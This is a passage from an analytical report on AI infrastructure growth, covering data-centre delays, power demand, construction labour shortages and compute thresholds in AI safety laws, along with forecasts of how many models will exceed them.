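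Later target dates have slipped more. In September 2025, OpenAI said that its sites in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, could grow to a combined 1.5 GW within 18 months, by March 2027. In April 2026, neither had any working capacity. Epoch AI expected the Milam County site to be complete at the end of 2028 and had no date for Lordstown, where some land had been cleared but no large data centre was under construction. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'* argues that building power plants as well as data centres has caused unexpected difficulties.

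These delays have a limited effect on growth. If compute grows 3.3x a year and every site opens four months late, the industry has about a third less compute on any given date than it would have had, but its compute grows as fast as before. Growth slows only if the delays keep getting longer, which Edelman and Ho expect to happen as projects become larger. The later dates for the biggest sites are consistent with that, but four or five sites are too few to establish a trend.

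### Local consent

Local opposition has become a second source of delay. On 3 November 2026, US voters backed limits on data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mainly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

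The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found states with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. The evidence on air pollution is clearer in Memphis, where nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near the first Colossus after xAI installed turbines there. At least six of the seven Stargate sites will use closed cooling systems that don't evaporate water. This addresses local objections to water use, but the systems need more electricity, which makes supplying power slightly harder.

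A vote or a ban doesn't necessarily reduce how much compute companies build. Lordstown's ban on future data centres blocks new projects there, but Epoch AI expected the affected site to have no more than 0.3 GW of the more than 9 GW planned for Stargate. In other cases, companies have moved capacity. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the neighbouring 900 MW site, so the project continued with a different user. xAI moved its turbines only a few miles, to another state.

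Some projects may be moving out of North America. The region accounted for 80% of the power that companies proposed for giant data centres in 2025 and 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026). The share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. If the worldwide total stayed close to its 2025 pace, as the study's title suggests, North American proposals fell by about a fifth. Uptime's figures don't show how much of the shift was due to local opposition, and many proposals never get built.

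Moving a project still delays it, because the developer has to find land, negotiate for power and apply for permits again. Companies have already begun building the sites that should open in 2027 and early 2028, and most of the new limits will matter more for projects that haven't started. If a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, the November votes are most likely to reduce US capacity from 2029 onwards.

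### Which step sets the pace

Chip supply probably still limits the industry as a whole more than power or construction does. Companies are ordering more chips than TSMC can make and may have to pay extra to exceed their allocations. They would have little reason to do so if they expected to have nowhere to run the chips. CSIS's claim about chips without power may well be true of particular companies, and Microsoft's late data-centre capacity this year shows that construction can delay spending too.

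At individual sites, power and cooling equipment seem to take longer than the buildings. Colossus 2 began working when its turbines were connected, and its capacity then did not grow until more power and cooling equipment was ready.

The balance is likely to shift if chip makers keep up their present growth. The world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. If their total compute grows 2.6x a year and becomes 1.4x more efficient, they will need about 1.9x more power each year:

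| End of year | World AI power capacity | Added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 GW | |
| 2026 | 56 GW | 26 GW |
| 2027 | 100 GW | 48 GW |
| 2028 | 190 GW | 89 GW |

The AI data centre capacity added worldwide in 2028 would need about eight times New York City's peak demand. If the United States had half of the world's AI capacity, as EPRI's 2025 paper assumed, US AI data centres would need about 50 GW at the end of 2027 and 95 GW a year later. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a forecast of only 20–30 GW by late 2027. In EPRI's newer study, all US data centres, including those not used for AI, use 9–17% of the country's electricity in 2030. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW is about 5% of US generation, which would make the top of that range roughly 100 GW.

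Those comparisons are rough, partly because data centres use only 60–80% of their capacity on average. Forecasts of data-centre power have also tended to be too low. EPRI's latest range is 60% higher than its previous one, and its estimate of 5 GW for US AI in August 2025 is hard to reconcile with 30 GW worldwide a few months later. Even so, if chips keep selling at the present rate, the United States would need to reach EPRI's high case for 2030 at least a year early. If utilities and turbine makers can't provide the power by then, it will replace chips as the main limit in 2028 or 2029.

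Growth in the largest single site's power may slow sooner. The largest site's IT power has doubled every ten months. At that pace, it would grow from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW to about 4,200 MW by the second quarter of 2028. The largest site Epoch AI knows of for that date is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW, which would mean growth of only 1.5x a year. However, Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started, and xAI built most of Colossus 2 in 16 months, so a larger site could still be built by then.

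A training run that followed the 5x trend would outgrow single sites before then. By the end of 2027, a 100-day run on that trend would need about 10 million H100-equivalents and more than 6 GW. Epoch AI expects the largest site at that date, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have 3.5 million H100-equivalents. The developer would have to train across about three sites of that size, or for more than nine months on one.

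The best evidence that power or construction had become the main limit would be a longer delay between the sale of a chip and its first use. Epoch AI has assumed that this delay is three to six months. With compute growing 2.6x a year, each extra month would reduce the amount in operation by about 8%. If the delay grew while chip makers' delivery times got shorter, chips would be sitting unused for lack of somewhere to run them. Longer waits for turbines, transformers and grid connections would also be evidence, as would finished buildings standing unused for much more than 150 days.

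## Whether skilled labour is the limit

A developer with chips, equipment and a power supply still needs skilled construction workers to connect them. These workers are scarce in the United States and take years to train. So far the largest AI developers have mostly found workers by outbidding other builders, and the evidence that the shortage has caused delays is clearer for homes than for data centres. Hiring will become much harder by 2028 if construction keeps pace with chip sales.

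### Trades and training

Electricians install the cables, switches and backup systems that carry power to the servers. According to CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, this work is more demanding than in a traditional data centre because a rack of AI servers draws 40–50 kW rather than 5–10 kW. Pipefitters and cooling technicians install the pipes, pumps and chillers that remove the heat. Line workers build the connection to the grid. Developers also need welders, steelworkers, crane operators and labourers.

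The supply of electricians, pipefitters and cooling technicians grows slowly because apprenticeships last four to five years. An apprentice electrician who starts now will qualify in 2030 or 2031. Apprentices do useful work while they train, about 2,000 hours a year for electricians, but only fully trained workers may handle live equipment. Training more apprentices also requires more instructors, and CSIS considers the shortage of instructors arguably the tightest limit on training. An electrician with data-centre experience can earn $80,000–120,000 a year, while teaching often pays $50,000–70,000.

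The property company JLL says that more than a fifth of US construction workers are over 55, and that the skilled trades lose five people to retirement for every two who join (Fortune, 2026). JLL also compares nearly 600,000 job adverts in a year with about 150,000 new workers from apprenticeships. That comparison probably exaggerates the shortage, because experienced workers changing employers fill many of the advertised jobs.

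### How many workers a gigawatt needs

CSIS has published the most detailed model of the labour that AI construction requires. It multiplies new capacity in megawatts by a number of person-years, each equal to one person's full-time work for a year. Applied to a 1 GW data centre that takes two years to build, its figures give:

| Work | Person-years per MW | Person-years for 1 GW | Average workforce over two years |
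|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, all trades | 5 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Electricians' part of that | 0.9 | 900 | 450 |
| New power plant of the same capacity | 6 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Transmission lines | 0.05 | 50 | 25 |

A developer that connects to a grid with spare capacity needs only the 2,500 people at the data centre, while one that also builds its own full-sized power plant needs about 5,500.

The electricians' 0.9 person-years equal 1,800 hours per megawatt, compared with 200–400 for an ordinary office building. The true figure could be higher, because CSIS took the mix of trades at data centres from federal employment data on firms that construct non-residential buildings. These firms often leave electrical work to specialist contractors, which appear separately in the data. KSAT's *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders’ need for electricians* (2026) reports the electricians' union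 as saying that electrical subcontractors receive 45–70% of a data centre's construction budget. Much of that money presumably pays for equipment. But if electricians did 45% of the work, a gigawatt would take 2,250 person-years of their time instead of 900.

Reported workforces are somewhat larger than the model implies. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which will have about 2 GW at first, had nearly 4,000 workers in early 2026, according to BIC Magazine. ENR expects more than 5,000 skilled workers at the peak. If Meta takes three to four years to build those 2 GW, the model gives an average of 2,500 to 3,300 workers. A peak of 5,000 would be normal for a project with that average.

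OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, fits the model less well. Oracle says the project created 9,000 construction jobs (Texas Public Radio, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, 2026). For 1.2 GW built over 29 months, the model gives an average of about 2,500 workers, or about 5,500 if a new power plant of the same capacity is included. Oracle's number may count everyone who ever worked there, and the company had a reason to choose a large number, because the city gave the project an 85% tax reduction. CSIS's figures are probably right to within a factor of two or three.

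The model's national totals depend mostly on how long the investment boom lasts. In the low case, investment peaks in 2025 and then falls back, as it did after the dot-com boom, and the United States needs 63,000 skilled workers beyond the growth already under way. In the middle case, investment grows until 2028 and the country needs just over 100,000 extra workers. In the high case, the boom continues through 2030, adds about 50 GW and requires about 140,000. As a rough check on the high case, building 50 GW at about 11 person-years per megawatt for data centres, power plants and lines together takes 550,000 person-years, or 110,000 workers for five years. An accelerating build-out would need more workers than that average towards the end.

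CSIS originally projected 80 GW for the high case, but cut this to 50 GW largely because AI chips are busy only about 60% of the time. Idle chips use less electricity, but electricians still have to wire a site for its peak demand. Building 80 GW would take 60% more labour than building 50 GW.

### Whether the country has enough workers

Growth in chip sales could soon require more workers than in CSIS's high case. If AI compute keeps growing 2.6x a year and half of it is in the United States, the country will add about 13 GW of AI data centres in 2026 and more than three times as much in 2028. The table applies CSIS's figures to those additions. The last column assumes that new power plants are built to supply all of the added capacity.

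| Year | US AI capacity added | Workers for data centres | Workers including power plants and lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 13 GW | 65,000 | 140,000 |
| 2027 | 24 GW | 120,000 | 260,000 |
| 2028 | 44 GW | 220,000 | 490,000 |

The number of workers needed would rise by 155,000 from 2026 to 2028 for data centres alone, and by 350,000 if power plants are included. CSIS's high case has only 140,000 extra workers by 2030. Workers would also be needed earlier than the table suggests, because a large site takes about two years to build.

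Data centres are a small part of US construction, so in principle they can draw many workers from other construction. Oxford Economics expects them to make up 4.5% of US construction activity in 2030. There is less room for growth among electricians. At CSIS's rate, the 2028 data centres would need 40,000 electricians, more than half the number working in Texas. At the higher rate based on the union's budget figures, they would need 100,000.

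Some widely quoted numbers are much larger. The American Edge Project, which campaigns for AI data centres, estimates that the country needs 1.35 million more tradespeople to build them on time, including half a million electricians. *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (Goldman, 2026) reports these figures. Meta's president has also spoken of roughly 500,000 electricians. At CSIS's rate, that many could wire about 560 GW in one year, almost exactly the total that companies now plan. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, expects companies to build only 180 GW of that total over the next decade. This would employ about 16,000 electricians throughout that decade at CSIS's rate, or 40,000 at the higher one.

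Another common figure, 349,000 new workers needed in 2026, is an estimate for all US construction by Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association. Metal Construction News' *Construction Industry Needs 349K Workers To Meet Demand* says most of that need reflects expected retirements, not extra building. Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026* says ABC's estimate was 439,000 for 2025 and more than half a million in each of the two years before. The industry's estimated need for new workers therefore fell while data-centre construction boomed. ABC expects it to rise to 456,000 in 2027.

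ABC's method would also give misleading results for data centres. Its model adds about 3,450 workers for every additional $1 billion of construction spending, according to Roofing Contractor (2026). A data centre for a gigawatt of AI servers costs about $14 billion excluding the computing hardware, or $7 billion a year over two years. At ABC's ratio, that would mean 24,000 workers, about ten times CSIS's estimate and far more than any reported crew. Much of the $14 billion buys generators, transformers and chillers, so each dollar employs fewer builders than in most other construction.

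### What surveys and wages show

The best evidence on the present shortage is a survey that the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), another trade association, conducted with the training body NCCER in July and August 2026. It had 1,830 respondents, 28% of whom had worked on a data centre in the previous year. The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) reports these effects of data-centre projects:

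| Effect | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| More competition for skilled workers | 58% |
| More pressure to raise wages | 49% |
| Open positions harder to fill | 36% |
| Higher staff turnover | 30% |

These percentages may be shares of a smaller group than all construction firms, although news reports often imply that they cover all firms. The analysis describes them in one place as shares of the firms "reporting on those effects", and in another as shares of contractors doing data-centre work. If they are shares of only the data-centre contractors, the 58% would be about 16% of all respondents. The percentages also don't show how large the effects were, since a firm that lost one electrician to a data centre could give the same answer as a firm that lost forty.

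Regional results are weaker still. Georgia had more data-centre construction under way in June than any other state, but only about six Georgia firms answered the survey, and a third of them reported the same pressures. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026) nevertheless describes the shortage of tradespeople as a limit on how fast companies can build.

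The national survey is more useful for comparing causes of delay. Across all types of construction, 42% of firms said a shortage of workers had delayed projects, compared with 29% for electrical equipment and 26% for government approvals and inspections. Firms that work on data centres named the availability of workers or subcontractors as their most common difficulty. The AGC wants more public money for training and a new visa for construction workers, so evidence of a severe shortage would help its case. However, the survey also includes results that weaken that case, such as a small fall in labour-related delays from 45% a year earlier.

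Pay has clearly risen, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Scripps News reports research by Skillit that found data-centre jobs pay about 32% more than other construction work. Skillit runs a hiring platform for construction workers and benefits from interest in the shortage, and the report gives no sample size. The gap is wider in Abilene, where the owner of a local electrical firm said he could pay around $20 an hour while data centres offered $35 plus overtime and living expenses, according to TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians*. These comparisons don't adjust for skill or experience, so part of the difference may reflect harder work.

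Even large wage increases add little to the cost of an AI data centre. The 5,000 person-years of labour for a 1 GW site cost $500 million at $100,000 each, a little over 1% of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole project. Doubling pay would add another $500 million. Unused chips lose about $7 billion of their value a year, so a one-month delay costs nearly $600 million. A developer should therefore be willing to double wages to finish a month earlier, and few homebuilders could match that pay.

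### Late data centres or late homes

Abilene is an example of this competition. Gene Lantrip, a local homebuilder, said houses took two months longer to finish than before the data centres arrived. His electrician had lost two lead workers and several helpers to the data centres. IT之家's *美国 AI 巨头争抢熟练建筑工，有电气公司一天被挖走 42 人* reports that in late November the same electrician told CNBC he knew of a company that had lost 42 workers in one day. He now estimated that data centres paid at least three times what he could. Several outlets, including The Texas Tribune, have covered the story, but much of the coverage relies on these two men, so it should be counted as one good local example.

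The problem seems to extend beyond Abilene. Oxford Economics found that building costs rose more than 7% in a year in markets such as Dallas, Pittsburgh and Baltimore, compared with 3.9% nationally, and attributed the pressure to concentrated data-centre construction. Some trades workers can double their wages by moving to data centres. Displacement is only one reason other construction has weakened. In the AGC survey, 55% of firms had at least one non-data-centre project cancelled, postponed or scaled back in six months, most often because of rising costs or expensive financing. Cancelled office and shop projects also free workers for data centres.

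There is less evidence that labour shortages have delayed the AI sites themselves. The most specific report is about Oracle, which moved the completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025). Unnamed people familiar with the work blamed shortages of labour and materials. Oracle disputed the report and told Fortune (2026) that its projects were "on schedule and on plan".

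In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that almost 40% of US data-centre projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The figure came from SynMax, which sells analysis of satellite images. Such images can show that a building is behind schedule but not why, so the newspaper relied on interviews with more than a dozen executives, who blamed permits and shortages of labour, power and equipment, according to a summary on longform.social. Goldman Sachs expects only about half of the AI capacity scheduled between now and 2028 to open on time, compared with a historical 72% for data centres, and considers construction permits the biggest hurdle.

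Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that many of the supposedly late projects never had realistic dates. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, reviews individual sites and sells the resulting forecasts. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast of the capacity that other firms would build and rent out changed by less than 5%. The real delays they describe in detail involve late equipment, bad weather, permits and, for an Oracle site in New Mexico, a missing gas pipeline.

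A labour shortage can be hard to separate from these other causes, because a contractor with too few electricians may take longer to install equipment, and the schedule will show only slow installation. But if workers were the main limit, the largest companies' completion dates should have slipped by much more than SemiAnalysis found. Tom's Hardware similarly calls power the primary constraint on new projects and skilled labour a possible secondary one.

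The companies with the most money seem to have had the least trouble hiring. In the AGC survey, 79% of contractors with more than $500 million in annual revenue had increased their workforce by at least 5% in the past year, compared with 34% of all firms. Smaller developers have less money to bid for workers and may have to wait until the larger ones finish. Joe Macejak of Marsh Risk, an insurance broker, told CNN that contractors can do nothing "if all the labor is tied up in existing projects".

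### Finding workers or needing fewer

Developers increasingly reserve workers before they have a finished design. According to a contractor in RCR Wireless News' *3 strategies for data center construction workforce crunch* (2025), they now award most electrical contracts when a data centre is still a conceptual drawing, and they share their building plans years ahead. This helps a developer keep to its schedule but doesn't increase the number of electricians.

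Travelling crews help where a site is far from a large city. Some of Microsoft's electricians commute as far as 75 miles or relocate temporarily. Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences. But crews need somewhere to live, and Abilene has had to expand its caravan parks and temporary housing. Hiring local electricians makes the housing problem worse, because they would otherwise be wiring new homes.

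Technology companies have begun to fund short courses. Meta is spending $115 million on a training academy with a job guarantee, according to Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026). ABC will run it at four centres. The first group in Houston started on 2 November, and groups there will have about 20 people and last five weeks, according to BIC Magazine's *Powering the digital future*. If each centre taught one such group at a time all year, the academy would train about 800 people a year, while data centres would need 55,000 more workers in 2027 than in 2026 if they kept up with chip sales. The academy could run many more groups at once, but a five-week course produces helpers, not licensed electricians. Helpers can still take over simpler tasks, which leaves trained workers more time for the rest.

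Prefabrication moves work from the site to a factory, where fewer people can often do it faster. The developer DataOne used this approach at a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius and planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months. The structure went up quickly, but late equipment and slow installation of the electrical and cooling systems stretched the schedule to 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider fast by industry standards. Prefabricated walls save little time if the electrical work takes the longest, so larger gains would have to come from factory-built power and cooling units.

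Immigration could add experienced workers sooner than apprenticeships can. CSIS recommends it as a short-term measure, along with courses that help foreign tradespeople qualify for US licences. Immigration enforcement, however, has recently reduced the supply of workers. In the AGC survey, 29% of firms reported some impact from enforcement in the previous six months, and 16% said their subcontractors had lost workers.

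### Workers for chip plants

Chip plants need some of the same trades, but also people who can install and adjust chip-making machines, a skill that few American construction workers have. In July 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers with the expertise to install the equipment, and the company sent technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's building unions disputed this explanation. Production began in the last quarter of 2024, so the delay was shorter than TSMC had expected. TSMC first planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2026, then postponed it to 2027 or 2028. It now expects to start in 2027, the earlier of those dates, which may mean that workers have become easier to find.

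Chip plants also need a large permanent staff, unlike data centres. Oracle expects about 1,000 long-term jobs at its Abilene data centre, and most others employ far fewer. A fab needs engineers and technicians for as long as it operates, and it can't reach full output until they have learned to run its machines well. The same applies to memory and packaging plants, which also require highly skilled workers, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*.

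Edelman and Ho's 2025 lead-time estimates for Epoch AI left out the time needed to train workers for a major expansion of chip production. They estimated that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, about as long as an apprenticeship. If a company starts training people when it decides to build, the new workers will be ready at about the same time as the fab, though too late to help construct it. If it waits until the fab is nearly finished, training could add years to the lead time unless it can bring in experienced staff from its other plants, as TSMC did.

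## Compute thresholds in law and how many models they catch

Several laws impose extra safety duties on AI developers based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the main American rules use 10^26. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 50 times the European threshold and five times the American one. The thresholds stay fixed while training runs grow, so more models pass them every year. Four models had passed the European threshold by the end of 2023, when negotiators agreed on it. One forecast is that 100 to 300 will have passed it by the end of 2028.

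| Rule | Threshold, FLOP | What counts towards it | Who can change the figure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Training, fine-tuning and private synthetic data | European Commission | In force |
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 | Training | Commerce Department | Revoked |
| AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10^26 | Training | Commerce Department | Dropped |
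| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | State legislature | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Original training and major updates | Commerce Department, upwards only | Bill in Congress |

### The European threshold

The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. The act presumes a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute.

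Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, test them against deliberate attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed some other parts of the act but not these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

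A company that modifies someone else's model can take on the same duties. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission presumes this when the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's AI Office assumed at the time that no existing modification was that large. Such modifications may not stay rare, because that much compute would cost only about $3 million at the price per FLOP Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4.

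The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports a revision. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). There has been no sign of a new figure since.

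### The American thresholds

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above that size and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates exceeded the threshold, so the order probably never applied to a finished model.

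The Biden administration used the same figure in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the framework as an attempt to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI by placing requirements on models above the threshold. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025.

California then adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The count includes post-training, so a model pretrained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP reaches the threshold if post-training makes up a fifth of its total compute. The law requires developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days. Some of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* says the aim was to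 keep the burden off smaller companies.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Illinois's House unanimously passed SB 315 in May 2026, which has the same transparency requirements as the other two laws and adds outside audits. It applies only to the very largest developers.

Congress is considering a national version, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act*, the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The bill covers companies that have started training such a model as well as those that have finished.

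*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says that large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and that the largest would also have to hire licensed outside auditors. A summary by PolicyRisk gives the threshold for this top group as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. PolicyRisk says the official would have to review them at least every two years. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill doesn't allow the Under Secretary to lower them. This should reassure critics who fear that a hostile regulator could extend the rules to smaller models, but if developers learned to train dangerous models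 with less compute, the regulator couldn't respond without a new law.

In September the bill was still in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could vote on a combined AI package in December. Trahan's office says the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law.

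### The dispute over a 10^25 line in the United States

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed national rules for developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The rules would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A government agency would review the compute and financial tests at least once a year. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Politico reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft bill, which the company said represented the framework's proposals.

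David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected the next day. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In late November he added that the leading models were at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect the large ones from competition.

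Sacks's figure for the gap agrees with the unofficial estimates for 2026 models. A training run of 10^25 FLOP is no longer expensive and would cost about $10 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP. Many startups could afford that, and chips keep getting cheaper, so the compute test alone would not exempt them from the law.

Anthropic answers this with the second test, saying in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that its proposed rules should apply only to companies above the revenue or spending line. The law firm Baker Botts also reads the framework as covering only the largest developers, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the bill keeps that test, a startup with a 10^25 FLOP model and $50 million in revenue would have no duties under it. Sacks still has a point when he says "eventually", because the framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation but not for the growth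 of the AI industry, and more companies will pass it each year. But a company with that much AI revenue can afford compliance far better than the small firms Sacks is worried about.

It is less clear whether a threshold would cover companies that adapt other developers' models. Many American firms now build products on Chinese models with downloadable weights. If the original developer's compute counted towards a company's total, the company could pass 10^25 FLOP with very little training of its own. The EU settled this with its one-third rule, but Anthropic's framework leaves the question open because it refers only to developers of models "requiring more than" 10^25 FLOP.

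Other critics found the draft too weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways, in comments Zvi collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. These critics objected to the draft's limits on state laws and to how rarely the government could block a model. Blocking one would require an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs has defended these "risk thresholds", which are unrelated to the compute threshold, while saying they may need another look.

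### Whether a threshold should rise or fall

Technical progress can be used to argue for either raising or lowering a compute threshold. The largest training runs have been growing about 5x a year, so they exceed a fixed threshold by a wider margin each year. Better algorithms have meanwhile reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by about 3x a year. If that rate held, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would need only about 4 × 10^23 at the end of 2026.

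Whether a threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on the purpose of the law. A law meant to cover the few most advanced models needs a rising threshold. If the law targets a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, a rising threshold would exempt models as dangerous as those it used to cover. Pinsent Masons describes how the EU could raise its threshold to reduce the large number of models that the Commission now has to presume risky, or lower it to recognise how much DeepSeek achieved with little compute.

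Anthropic's framework acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. One advantage of a compute threshold over a capability threshold is that developers can estimate before training whether a model will cross it.

### How the two forecasts work

Kumar and Manning published the first detailed forecast of model counts in April 2025. They began with all the compute used for AI and worked down to individual models. They projected that the total would grow 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of two annual growth rates: Dean's projection of 3.4x a year, which they gave three times the weight, and the 6.3x a year by which training compute grew in Epoch AI's database from 2017 to 2023.

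They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest model would take between 5% and 50% of the training compute. At 50%, there would be enough compute for at most two models of that size, and at 5%, enough for 20.

Kumar and Manning used past data to divide the compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini Ultra, used about 90% of all training compute. Models in the next tenfold band down used about 9%. Kumar and Manning assumed this pattern would continue. Their program drew models at random from each band until it had used up the band's compute, then counted how many were above each threshold. They repeated this 1,000 times with different inputs.

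A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) worked in the other direction, starting from the largest run. It estimated that run's compute by multiplying the cost of the largest cluster by the computing speed that a dollar buys and by the length of the run. It also estimated how many notable models developers would release each year, and drew each model's training compute, relative to the largest run, from the historical distribution. A model is notable if it meets at least one of several criteria, such as wide use, high training cost or record performance.

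In Epoch AI's median scenario, training compute grows 4.6x a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. The number of notable models grows 18% a year. Two other scenarios show what happens if these trends change:

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run, 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 68 | 61 |
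| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 162 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 310 | 528 |

"Near" means using more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment. The aggressive scenario would need about 700 GW of power in 2030 for training alone, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely. The median scenario would need about 50 GW. Epoch AI first assumed larger clusters in both scenarios, but reduced them after finding that they would need an unreasonable amount of power.

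The two forecasts are close for 2026 and then separate. The table gives totals to date, with Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals and Epoch AI's outer scenarios in brackets:

| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
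| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 (61–528) |

Epoch AI expects the number of models above 10^26 FLOP to reach 80 a year earlier than Kumar and Manning do. It expects the largest training run to grow faster and developers to release more models each year. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their similar results for 2026 are weaker evidence than if they had used separate datasets.

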